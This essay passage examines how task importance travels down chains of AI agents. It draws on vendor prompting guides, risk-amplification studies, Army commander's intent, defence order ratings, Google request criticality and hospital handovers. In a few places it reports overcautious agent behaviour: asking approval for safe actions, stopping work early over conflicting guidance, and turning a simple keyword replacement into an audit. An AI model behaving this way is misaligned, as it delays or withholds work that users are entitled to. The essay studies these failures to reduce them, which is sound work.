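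According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so a line written to make an older model use a tool more often may make these models use it too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". This advice is specific to those two models. Anthropic has since released several newer ones, and it asks developers to retest model-specific advice before applying it to other models.

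OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly recommends keeping ALWAYS, NEVER, must and only for true invariants, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgment calls, including when to search and whether to keep going, OpenAI prefers decision rules. How far to read into a contract is a judgment call, so by this advice B should write "open every schedule that the clause refers to" instead of "this is CRITICAL".

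Repeating an instruction can exaggerate its importance, just as capital letters can. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to state each instruction once, because repeating phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions. A chain of agents can repeat an instruction by accident. If the project file, the orchestrator and B each include a reminder to be careful, C receives three, and a model that treats repetition as emphasis will be more cautious than anyone wanted.

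Emphatic instructions can also conflict with each other. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports finding both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" in a single request to Claude Code. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to reason through the conflict first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file (a file of instructions for a particular kind of work) can cause GPT-6 Astra to pause and stop work early. An emphatic line in a file that B has never opened could therefore hold up C's search.

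Neither company shows that removing the emphasis alone improves results. Anthropic cut more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The cuts included many strongly worded rules, but also examples, repeated instructions and material the model can now look up when needed. In a sample of OpenAI's internal runs, leaner system prompts raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and reduced total tokens by 41 to 66 percent. OpenAI calls these figures directional, and emphasis was only one of several things that could have changed in those prompts.

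The companies still use emphasis themselves. Anthropic's page includes a sample prompt with the words "DO NOT use ordered lists", and one of OpenAI's samples for GPT-5.5 begins "You must always start with an intermediary update".

This advice is about how firmly a model should follow an instruction, which is different from how much depends on the task. It is also consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that urging a model to do well improves its writing, because extra effort usually helps an essay, while calling a tool too often wastes time and money.

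Anthropic also suggests giving a reason. In its example, the developer replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can generalise from that reason, for instance to other symbols that are hard to pronounce, much as C could generalise from the client's condition.

Labeling too many tasks "critical" can also make the label less informative. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 are critical and the sender always labels them as such. If it also labels 10 of the other 90, a labeled task has a 10 / 20, or 50 percent, chance of being critical. If it labels 45 of the others, the chance falls to 10 / 55, or 18 percent. If it labels all 90, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with no labels.

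A person who receives a hundred such messages learns to discount them, but a new subagent sees only one brief and has no record of how the sender used the word before, so it may well take "critical" at face value. In that case the label keeps its effect on each subagent, but the system as a whole puts too much effort into the 90 minor tasks. The parent agent can see all the briefs it has written, so it is better placed to notice that it has called everything critical.

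### When the receiver adds the alarm

A receiver can also exaggerate a message that the sender wrote accurately. Laura Giurge and Vanessa Bohns (2021) studied this with work email in *You don't need to answer right away!* In their experiments, people who received non-urgent emails, especially outside working hours, overestimated how quickly the sender expected a reply. A short line from the sender saying the reply could wait reduced the misunderstanding.

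These experiments studied urgency, not importance, and their subjects were people, who worry about what colleagues think of them. But a subagent could also easily overestimate its task, since its brief contains little else. Some agents already turn a keyword replacement into a small audit. Telling the agent that formats the price table "a rough version is fine" could save effort, just as telling someone that a reply can wait does.

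When a message passes through several people, the alarm it conveys can persist even as facts are lost. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. Almost none of the participants had heard of it. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed the topic freely with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. There were 15 chains, and the analysis covered up to ten people in each.

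The researchers identified 61 pieces of information across all the conversations. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the second conversation, and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. People added 7 new pieces along the way, 2 of which survived. Losses were heaviest at the start of the chain, and after that each piece had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step, which matches the γ of 0.8 used earlier to illustrate decay.

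The researchers separately counted the sentences that presented triclosan as dangerous and those that presented it as safe. Both kinds became rarer, but the reassuring sentences disappeared faster. According to their fitted curves, about 24 percent of the warnings and 11 percent of the reassurances remained at the tenth position. Warnings therefore made up a growing share of these sentences even as their number fell. If a message had started with equal numbers of each, about 69 percent of the remaining sentences would be warnings by the end.

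A message that drops a condition and inflates the concern behind it would be especially unhelpful to a subagent. Suppose the orchestrator explains that the client will sign only if it can leave within a year at little cost. Two hops later, C might read that the client is "extremely concerned about exit risk". C will then work hard without knowing what would count as a good answer.

Moussaïd and colleagues found that people adjusted the message towards their own opinions. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to keep the warnings and drop the reassurances, and those who thought it less dangerous tended to do the opposite, although the correlation was weak (0.25). The listeners then moved part of the way towards what they had heard. In the researchers' model of this, a listener's new view is

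α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀),

where α₀ is the listener's earlier view of the risk from 0 to 1, σ is the share of warnings among the warnings and reassurances in the message, and s is the strength of the influence. The experiment gave an estimate of 0.45 for s. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message with 80 percent warnings would therefore move to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.53, and pass on a more worrying message than they would have before.

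The participants were already inclined to worry, with an average starting view of 0.65. That figure is a proxy based on their views about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, because they didn't know about triclosan. In simulations, groups that started out unconcerned pushed the message towards reassurance. Even a balanced message among neutral people could drift to either extreme, as small random changes built on each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chain amplifies its members' existing beliefs than that it always makes things sound worse. If all the agents in a chain run on the same model and share a tendency to see contract searches as routine, the chain could amplify that tendency too, and the stated importance would fall.

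Other experiments with people found that reassurance can spread more readily than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could signal to their neighbours that a situation was dangerous or safe. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances travelled faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports that this changed with practice. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. A subagent with no memory of earlier jobs doesn't get the benefit of that practice.

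Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays of language models give mixed hints about whether agents would exaggerate importance or play it down. Wording drifted towards the moderate, which suggests that a model might tone down an alarming brief, but words such as "ensure" also spread, which suggests that it might make a calm one more insistent. Neither of the relayed texts was about the importance of a task.

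## How do military orders say what matters most?

Commanders in the United States Army convey importance by explaining in prose what each task is for and by ranking their units. The explanation helps a unit decide what to do when the plan breaks down. To rank units, commanders name one the main effort and list which get artillery and other support first, so it is clear which has priority when two want the same guns.

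The military chain of command is longer than most chains of agents. A brigade's goal takes four hops to reach a squad of about nine soldiers, passing through a battalion, a company, and a platoon.

### What goes into an order

According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a standard order has five paragraphs. They cover the situation, the mission, the execution (who does what), sustainment (such as supplies and medical care), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to reach them). The format has no separate section for what matters most, so a reader has to gather that from several parts of the order.

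The Army wants commanders to state the who, what, when, where and why of each task, with most emphasis on the why, which is the task's purpose. If the task is "occupy Hill 40", the purpose might be "to keep the enemy from firing on the bridge". Commanders are supposed to specify the result and let subordinates choose the method.

The commander's intent is a short statement of the whole operation's purpose and end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. It can also list key tasks, which the whole force has to accomplish, with the purpose of each. The idea comes from a German practice called *Auftragstaktik*, and the Army first put commander's intent into its main field manual in 1982. Commanders should write the statement themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, recalled that other people drafted the rest of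 his orders but he always wrote the intention, usually the shortest paragraph.

A commander's intent should be easy to remember and clear to soldiers two levels down, so a battalion commander writes for the platoons as well as the companies. Each commander's intent must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, which Army orders normally restate in the first paragraph. If a company commander weakens the battalion's purpose, the platoon leader can still compare that version with the battalion's own words, a second source that the simple decay formula leaves out.

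Military orders rank priorities most explicitly by designating a main effort. The Marine Corps Association's *On Main Effort* describes the Marines' usage, which is close to the Army's. The commander picks one subordinate unit, gives it most of the resources, and directs the other units to support it, on the theory that if this unit succeeds, the operation probably will too. In Air Combat Command's *The main effort*, an Air Force officer who served alongside the Army in Korea describes it as the action most critical to success at a given moment. The designation can therefore move from one unit to another as the operation goes on.

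Priority of fires is the order in which units get artillery support if several ask for it at once. Commanders set similar priorities for engineers, medical evacuation and other support. Even a one-page order format for Army cadets, from Arkansas Tech University, combines prose with explicit ranking. The cadet states the mission as a task and a purpose, expands the purpose in the intent, designates the main effort, and gives the priority of fires.

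### Why one main effort is different from a high rating

A commander with three companies can rate all three "high" priority but can name only one the main effort. Naming a main effort therefore forces a choice that the commander could avoid with a rating scale.

Suppose a battalion has three companies, each with three platoons of three squads. If every leader names a main effort, 9 of the 27 squads are the main effort of their own platoon, but only one of those is in the main-effort platoon of the main-effort company. As with the "critical" tasks in the earlier three-way split, a squad that knows only its own designation can't tell local from global importance. If it also knows its platoon's and company's designations, it can tell whether it is that one squad.

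The designation forces the commander to make a trade-off, as a wartime steel allotment does, because giving one company extra artillery leaves less for the others.

Naming a main effort gives limited information about importance. It doesn't show how much more one task matters than another, and it doesn't rank the remaining units. A supporting task can also be indispensable, since the main effort may fail if a supporting unit does. The main effort can also be poorly chosen. George Mason University gives an example of a flawed plan in which the main effort's task doesn't accomplish the purpose of the whole plan, and suggests changing the unit's task or naming a different unit so that the main effort serves that purpose.

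### An order for a bridge crossing

In *Tactics 101*, a series for general readers, Baillergeon and Sutherland (2006) show how a commander might give the main effort the task of controlling a decisive hill, support it with engineers and artillery, and use another unit to keep the enemy off a nearby road. The following order for an invented bridge crossing uses the same structure. The commander of Company A gives it to three platoons:

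1. Situation. An enemy force is defending the far bank of the river. A relief convoy must cross on its way to Harlow, where the garrison is running out of food. Battalion commander's intent: the convoy reaches Harlow by 0800 with most of its trucks.
2. Mission. Company A seizes Mill Bridge by 0500 so that the convoy can cross the river.
3. Execution. Intent: the convoy gets across without enemy fire stopping it. 1st Platoon, the main effort, seizes the bridge so that the trucks can use it. 2nd Platoon occupies Hill 40 by 0430 to keep the enemy from firing on the convoy as it crosses. 3rd Platoon stays in reserve, ready to take over 1st Platoon's task. Priority of fires: 1st Platoon, then 2nd, then 3rd.
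4. Sustainment. Engineers and medical evacuation go to 1st Platoon first.
5. Command and signal. The company commander moves with 1st Platoon and uses the company radio channel.

2nd Platoon's task then goes down two more levels. The platoon leader sends a squad to the south slope of Hill 40 to stop enemy vehicles from reaching the river road. The squad leader places a machine-gun team above a road junction so that no vehicle can get within range of the convoy. The task gets narrower at each level, but its purpose is still to protect the convoy. If each leader had passed on only the task, the gunners would know only that they had to cover a junction.

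At 0510 the enemy blows up the bridge. The radio is jammed. From Hill 40, the leader of 2nd Platoon sees the convoy turn towards a ford two kilometres to the south, which the platoon's weapons can't reach from the hill. An unoccupied ridge overlooks the ford.

A platoon that knows only its task stays on Hill 40 as ordered, even though the bridge it was guarding is gone, and the enemy is free to fire on the trucks at the ford. If the platoon also knows the purpose, it moves to the ridge. The platoon leader could still think the operation ended when the bridge fell, because the company's mission was to seize Mill Bridge. Knowing the battalion's intent removes that doubt, because the battalion wants the convoy in Harlow and the trucks can still get there by the ford.

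A priority rating couldn't have produced this decision. If the company commander had marked Hill 40 "critical" without giving a reason, the platoon would probably have held the hill more stubbornly. The priority of fires is also out of date, since it puts 1st Platoon first and 1st Platoon no longer has a bridge to seize. It is still useful if both platoons call for artillery before anyone can change it, because the gunners need some rule for choosing between them.

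The U.S. Army expects subordinates to depart from the plan in a case like this. If there is time, they should try to reach the commander. If there isn't, they weigh whether the benefit is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. The platoon leader might leave a squad on Hill 40 in case 1st Platoon, still on the riverbank, depends on it for protection. When in doubt, subordinates should act if they can stay within the intent.

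A purpose doesn't replace coordination, however. Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel, gives an example in the Army journal *Military Review* (2000). In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a target, a route and 48 hours, then kept very little control. At one point a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The U.S. Army's manual therefore recommends more detail for phases that need precise timing, such as the flight and landing of an air assault, and less for the ground fighting that follows.

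### Briefing the order back

After receiving an order, Army subordinates work out their own plan and brief it back to the commander, who can correct a misunderstanding before anybody acts on it. Commanders should also deliver their intent in person where possible, so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear.

In April 1864, General Ulysses Grant wrote to General William Sherman, asking him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant didn't state this aim in the passage that the Army reproduces. Sherman had worked out how his part helped the others, which is better evidence that he understood the order than repeating it would have been.

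### How often subordinates matched the intent

Shattuck also reports an experiment on how well commanders communicate intent. It tested whether subordinates could predict what their commander would want, which is close to knowing what matters to the commander but doesn't measure it directly.

The participants were the commanders of four active-duty battalions (two armor, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry) and 16 company commanders, four from each battalion. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief them back. The company commanders believed the exercise was practice in writing orders, while the battalion commanders knew it was about intent.

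Each battalion then received two reports of a changed situation. In the first, something prevented the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the second, the companies had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide both decisions. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders separately said what they would do. The battalion commanders then judged whether the answers matched.

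Sixteen company commanders with two reports each produced 32 decisions, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53 percent) as matches. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. Another three decisions were substantially different, but the battalion commander felt that the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions matched (34 percent).

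With so few decisions the figures are rough. Even if all 32 were independent, the standard error of the 53 percent would be

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 32) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points, and it is probably larger because each person answered twice and the 16 came from only four battalions. The experiment also had no group that worked without an intent statement, so it can't show how much the statements helped. Both situations were ones that the plan didn't cover, which made agreement harder than in routine work. A mismatch wasn't necessarily a bad decision either, since a company commander could have had a better idea than the battalion commander.

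Company commanders whose decisions matched the intent usually began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and recognised the need to coordinate with neighbouring units. Commanders whose decisions didn't match generally did not refer to the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when a surprise elsewhere threatened the battalion's larger goals.

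Other mismatches had little to do with purpose. One commander decided to move his unit when there wasn't time, so the enemy would have caught it on the flank. A few refused to act without more information, and some ignored information they had. In some cases the two commanders disagreed on what a doctrinal term meant. Shattuck gives the example of "delay", which could lead to a wrong decision if they define it differently.

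Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders didn't seem to match noticeably better. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months, but 16 people are too few to rule out an effect.

The subordinates had also all briefed their orders back, and many still diverged. A briefing about the original plan can show that a subordinate understands it, but it doesn't test what the subordinate will do after the plan fails. To test that, Shattuck proposes training in which the commander and each subordinate are separately videotaped reasoning aloud about the same three to five surprises, then watch the recordings together to find out where their thinking differs.

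### Long, vague and formulaic intent

Intent statements have attracted a lot of criticism, much of it from inside the Army. Researchers asked student officers what an intent statement should contain. Some said two elements and others five, and some wanted a structured process while others wanted an informal one. Gary Klein, a decision-making researcher, collected 97 real statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200.

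Shattuck describes a brigade commander who was proud of his clear intent statements. Before an exercise, the commander wrote one of roughly 200 words that stated the purpose briefly and then described at length what each unit would do, including the roads and hills involved. A subordinate who couldn't carry out one of those steps would have failed to meet the intent, even if they achieved the purpose another way.

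Later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander answered, with some irritation, that this was his priority, and that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force wouldn't be able to get through. Shattuck considers this a clearer statement of intent than the written one. By naming what would fail without the battalion's task, the brigade commander showed how much it mattered and why. This worked even though the battalion was apparently supporting someone else's main effort.

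Even a short statement of intent has to rule something out to be useful. "Defeat the enemy with minimal losses and be ready for future operations" would fit almost any battle, so it wouldn't help the leader on Hill 40 choose between the hill and the ridge.

The Army's *Mission Command* says a statement of commander's intent should normally be no longer than a brief paragraph and should explain the broader purpose instead of repeating the "why" of the mission. It requires no set format, which addresses the complaint about formulas. The end state should describe the actual conditions of the enemy, the terrain and friendly troops, which makes it harder to write a statement that would fit any battle.

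Mission command is the U.S. Army's name for leading through intent. In 2019, General Townsend, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, acknowledged in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere" because practice didn't match the theory. The Army rewrote its manual that year, partly because it had been using the term for several different things. Clearer wording addresses the confusion, but a commander who explains the purpose and then dictates every step will still seem insincere.

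Better wording would not fix most of the failures in the experiment, because the statements already contained enough information. Shattuck blames Army schools, which teach officers to write an intent statement but give them almost no practice in interpreting one after the situation has changed. Planning time is also a problem. The officers in the experiment had a week, but Perez (2025) notes in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* that Army courses rarely teach lieutenants and sergeants to plan under severe time pressure.

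### Which of these a subagent has

The Army's approach depends on more than written orders. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its requirements. Officers build these through years of common training. They also know what neighbouring units are doing, brief their plans back, and ask questions.

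A subagent that runs on the same model as the agent above it has the same training, so the two may be more alike than two officers who went to the same school. That probably helps them understand ordinary words the same way. But they may also share blind spots, and they have no common doctrine on what to do with a task marked "high". Agents from different companies have even less in common.

The leader of 2nd Platoon hears the whole company order and knows that 1st Platoon is at the bridge, but C usually sees only its own brief and not the neighbouring tasks. If B calls the clause search the main effort, C can't tell which tasks it outranks unless B says so. B could add one sentence, such as "Of the five parts of this review, the cost of leaving matters most, and the price table is the first thing to drop."

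Agents can brief an order back if someone arranges it. Claude Code's advice to delegating agents already includes explaining why a task matters, and B could also ask C to return its understanding of the task and a short plan, then message it to go ahead. This takes an extra exchange and some tokens, so it would make sense for the contract review but not for formatting a table. A fluent paraphrase would be weak evidence that C understood the task, since a language model can restate a brief easily. B would learn more by asking C what it will do if the clause refers to a document that isn't in the files.

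C has fewer ways to ask questions than an officer does. If it can't get an answer, it needs the purpose in its brief for the same reason the platoon leader with the jammed radio does. The Army's rule about two levels would be easy to copy. The orchestrator would write the client's condition for B in words that C could also use, and B would repeat them at the top of C's brief before adding the task and its purpose.

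Researchers could repeat Shattuck's experiment cheaply with agents and add the comparison it lacked, between a bare task, a task marked "main effort", a task with its purpose, and a task with both. In each of hundreds of runs, B would say what it wants C to do if Schedule 3 mentions a missing side letter, and C would decide what to do from its brief alone. A separate judge would compare the two answers, because B might count near misses as matches.

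## Which priority labels survive a long chain?

A priority label is most likely to survive a long chain if each receiver copies it unchanged instead of rewording it. It also needs a rule or program that makes the last receiver act on it. Army commanders rewrite their orders for each level below them, while American defence suppliers and Google's servers pass down a short code. A code such as the suppliers' "DX" carries far less information than a sentence about purpose, but it is hard to weaken by accident because it can't be reworded into something milder.

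Copying a priority label unchanged isn't always right, though. Some operating systems raise a minor task's priority while a more important task waits for it, and at each change of shift, doctors reassess how ill their patients are.

### One defence order and two subcontractors

The United States still rates defence orders, as it did during the Second World War, when the top grades filled up, but it now uses only two grades. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, orders rated DX take preference over those rated DO, and both take preference over unrated orders. The system's rules begin at *Authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

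The President holds the power to rate orders but has delegated it to several departments. According to the law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the Department of Agriculture has authority over food, for example, and the Department of Commerce over most industrial goods. Commerce in turn authorises other agencies to rate orders for approved programmes. The Defense Department reserves the DX rating for a short list of programmes that its Secretary or Deputy Secretary has approved.

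Suppose the Navy orders a navigation system for delivery on December 1 and rates the order DO-A3. The A3 identifies the defence programme and gives the order no extra priority. The contractor needs circuit boards, and the board maker needs semiconductors. The order then goes down the chain like this:

1. The contractor orders the boards for September 1. Its order must include the rating DO-A3, the delivery date, an authorised signature, and a statement that the receiver has to follow the regulation.
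2. The board maker has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing. It can't refuse because it is busy with unrated work. If it can meet everybody's dates, it changes nothing. If it can't, it delays the unrated customers.
3. The board maker orders chips for June 15, again with the rating DO-A3.
4. The chip maker has already accepted another DO order that would occupy its machines until June 20. The two orders have equal priority, so it must turn down June 15 and offer the earliest date it can meet, say June 25.
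5. A DX order arrives, and the chip maker can't fill it on time without delaying the DO-A3 chips. It puts the DX order first, and must immediately give the board maker the reason and a new date. If the boards will now be late too, the board maker must notify the contractor.

Each firm passed on the same rating, which is close to a measure of importance, but worked out its own delivery date, which sets the urgency. The regulation requires an actual date, not "immediately" or "as soon as possible".

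*Extension of priority ratings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires firms to copy the rating "from contractor to subcontractor to supplier throughout the entire supply chain". A firm can use a rating only if it has received a rated order or has permission, and it can't upgrade DO to DX when it passes the rating on. It also can't use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get something sooner than it needs it. If it fills a DX order from its own stock, it can replace that stock only with a DO order.

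Cancellations also have to travel down the chain. *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders* requires a firm to tell its suppliers promptly when it changes a rating, and to cancel its rated orders, or the ratings on them, when it no longer needs the items to fill a rated order. If the Navy cancels the navigation system, the chips should lose their rating too. No such rule covers C, so it may keep studying clause 14 after the supplier's finances have ruled out the contract.

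### Where the ratings fail

GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that selected agencies placed over 2.5 million ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly a thousand a day. With so many rated orders, a firm that mostly does defence work may have a schedule that is nearly all DO. When orders have the same rating, the regulation gives priority to the one with the earlier delivery date, and if those dates match, to the one that arrived first.

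Firms sometimes don't copy the rating. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that companies with rated orders did not always understand their duty to pass the rating to suppliers. PJR's training webinar slides (2013) list missing ratings on orders to subcontractors among government inspectors' most frequent findings, along with internal systems that didn't distinguish rated from unrated orders. The slides are old and give no figures. DCMA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contracts, says on its page *Defense Priorities & Allocations System (DPAS)* that the scheme is meant to be "largely self-executing with a minimum of oversight", so it depends heavily on each firm's paperwork.

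The regulation also lets a firm stop passing the rating down the chain on orders below $125,000, or below half of a federal purchasing threshold if that is higher, provided it can get the goods on time without it. This saves paperwork, but a late $40,000 batch of chips can hold up a navigation system worth millions, so the board maker has to judge correctly whether the chips will arrive on time without the rating.

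*Violations, penalties, and remedies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a wilful violation of the rules a crime. A parallel regulation with the same title gives the Act's maximum penalty as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Under *Notification of failure to comply*, Commerce can respond to an honest mistake by writing to the firm with the correction it wants, and may treat a failure to make that correction as wilful.

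The law also prevents a commercial customer from recovering damages if the board maker delays the customer's order to fill a rated one, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. This gives the board maker a reason to follow the rating even when an unrated customer complains more than the Navy does.

The ratings depend on Congress renewing the law. Most of the Act lapsed on September 30, 2025. Agencies then couldn't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but existing rated contracts stayed in force, according to the same alert by Haynes Boone, a law firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says Congress later revived the Act and extended it to September 30, 2026. The Straits Times reported that President Trump invoked the Act on October 22, 2026, to finance oil projects. That suggests Congress has extended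 it again, though the financing powers are separate from the ratings.

### What Google drops first

When somebody loads a web page from a large company, the first server usually sends requests to other servers, which send more of their own. If a server deep in this chain is overloaded, it has to reject some requests. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes giving each request one of four levels of criticality to help the server choose what to reject.

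Suppose one team's requests have a quota of 1,000 units of processor time per second but currently need 1,400. With an invented mix of requests, Google's rule gives this result:

| Level | What Google uses it for | Units needed | Units served |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Requests whose failure would seriously affect users | 300 | 300 |
| CRITICAL | Default for live services | 500 | 500 |
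| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Default for batch jobs, which can try again later | 250 | 200 |
| SHEDDABLE | Work that can often be unavailable | 350 | 0 |

The server rejects requests at one level only if it is already rejecting everything at the levels below. It therefore rejects all 350 units of SHEDDABLE work first, then 50 units of SHEDDABLE_PLUS, and nothing from the two critical levels. When the problem is an overloaded server rather than a team over its quota, the server also rejects the lower levels sooner.

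Netflix has a similar system. In an example from InfoQ (2025), a group of servers starts to reject non-critical requests when its processors are 60 percent busy, and critical ones only at 80 percent.

Google separates criticality from the need for a quick answer. Search suggestions that appear while a user types are useless if they arrive late, but users lose little if they never arrive, so a busy server can drop them.

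Engineers usually set a request's criticality level in the system closest to the user's browser or phone. If request A leads a server to send requests B and C, Google's software gives both A's level by default, and does the same at every later hop. Engineers override this default only at specific points where they see a reason. Before Google standardised this, many of its systems used their own definitions of criticality, which often didn't match.

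Google's engineers have discussed adding more levels to classify requests more finely. They found that four levels covered almost every service, and adding more would increase the resources needed to run the systems that use them.

Copying priority labels automatically can overstate a request's importance. A critical request to open an inbox may trigger a minor request for a decorative picture, which is also labelled CRITICAL unless an engineer overrides it. Netflix's version gives services more freedom to correct this. According to InfoQ, a service can lower the priority of the requests it sends but can't raise it, so no service can move its own work ahead by relabelling it.

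Google can also limit how much each team uses at each level. A team that marked all its traffic CRITICAL_PLUS could run out of quota at that level and have requests rejected. The chapter is from the book's first edition. Google has since published a completely rewritten edition, so its current practice may differ.

### When an important task waits for a minor one

Netflix's ban on raising priorities makes sense for a request that serves only the request above it, but it would cause trouble if something more important were waiting for the same work. Engineers of real-time systems had this problem decades ago, and Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) analysed a remedy in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*. Priorities in such systems often reflect deadlines rather than importance, but the remedy works the same way for either.

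On a single processor, the highest-priority task that is ready normally runs first. Some tasks share data that only one of them may use at a time, so a task takes a lock before it touches the data and releases the lock afterwards. Suppose there are three tasks, with low, medium and high priority:

1. At 0 milliseconds, the low-priority task takes the lock. It needs the data for 3 milliseconds.
2. At 1 millisecond, the high-priority task becomes ready and asks for the lock. It has to wait, so the low-priority task continues.
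3. At 2 milliseconds, the medium-priority task becomes ready. It doesn't need the lock, but it outranks the low-priority task, so it takes over the processor for 50 milliseconds.
4. At 52 milliseconds, the low-priority task resumes. It releases the lock at 53, and the high-priority task can finally go ahead.

The high-priority task has waited 52 milliseconds, 50 of them for a medium-priority task that doesn't use the lock. This is called priority inversion. If more medium-priority tasks kept arriving, the wait could go on indefinitely.

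With priority inheritance, the low-priority task takes on the high priority at 1 millisecond, when the high-priority task starts to wait for it. The medium-priority task can no longer interrupt the low-priority task, which releases the lock at 3 milliseconds and returns to low priority. The high-priority task therefore waits only 2 milliseconds.

In general,

effective priority = the highest of the task's own priority and the effective priorities of all the tasks waiting for it.

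The rule also applies along a chain. If the high-priority task is waiting for a second task, which is waiting for a third, the second and third tasks both inherit the high priority.

Under basic inheritance, two tasks can still block each other forever if each holds a lock the other needs, and a task that uses several locks may have to wait for each in turn. Sha and colleagues describe a stricter version, the priority ceiling protocol, which prevents the first problem and limits the wait to one task's use of one lock.

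### The resets on Mars

NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on July 4, 1997, and within days its computer began resetting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described the cause that December in *What Really Happened on Mars?* A low-priority task that collected weather data held a lock that a high-priority task needed to distribute data around the spacecraft. Medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running, so it couldn't release the lock. A scheduling task then detected that the data hadn't been distributed by the deadline and reset the computer.

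The resets didn't destroy data the spacecraft had already collected, but each one postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. Engineers reproduced the failure on a copy of the spacecraft's system in the laboratory. The operating system already offered priority inheritance, but it was off for that lock. The engineers sent up a change that turned it on, which fixed the problem. The team had seen the fault before landing but couldn't reproduce it when they tried to trace it.

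Collecting weather data was always a minor task, but while it held the lock, it was as important as the task waiting for it. Agents that share files could have the same problem. Suppose agent D has reserved the user's report to tidy its headings, and C can't add the fee from Schedule 3 until D finishes. If a dispatcher keeps starting other work ahead of D because headings are unimportant, the most important finding will be delayed.

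A task tracker can hide a problem like this. If a critical task is waiting for a minor one, an agent that asks Beads for unblocked tasks will see only the minor one of the two, perhaps near the bottom of the list, unless somebody has raised its priority.

### How ill is the patient?

When doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctor gives the incoming one a list of patients. The incoming doctor takes over responsibility for the patients rather than part of someone else's job, so this isn't delegation in the sense used here. But the incoming doctor does have to decide quickly whom to watch, often without having met any of the patients.

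I-PASS is a patient handover method named for its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. The outgoing doctor first classes each patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", who might get worse. Contingency planning covers what to do if a foreseeable problem occurs. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard, much as Army subordinates brief an order back.

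Each doctor has to assess the patient again instead of copying the previous severity label, because a patient who was stable in the morning can be unstable by night. The label's accuracy depends on the judgement of whoever gives it.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the method in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They studied a total of 10,740 patient admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, before and after the hospitals introduced the method. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

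The study had no control group of hospitals, so other changes during the study could have contributed. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed about the same, at 3.0 and then 2.8 events per 100 admissions, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

The study can't show how much the severity label contributed, because the hospitals introduced it together with the other four parts of the handover. They also added training in teamwork and communication, observation by senior doctors, and a campaign to keep the method in use. Any of these changes could have prevented errors.

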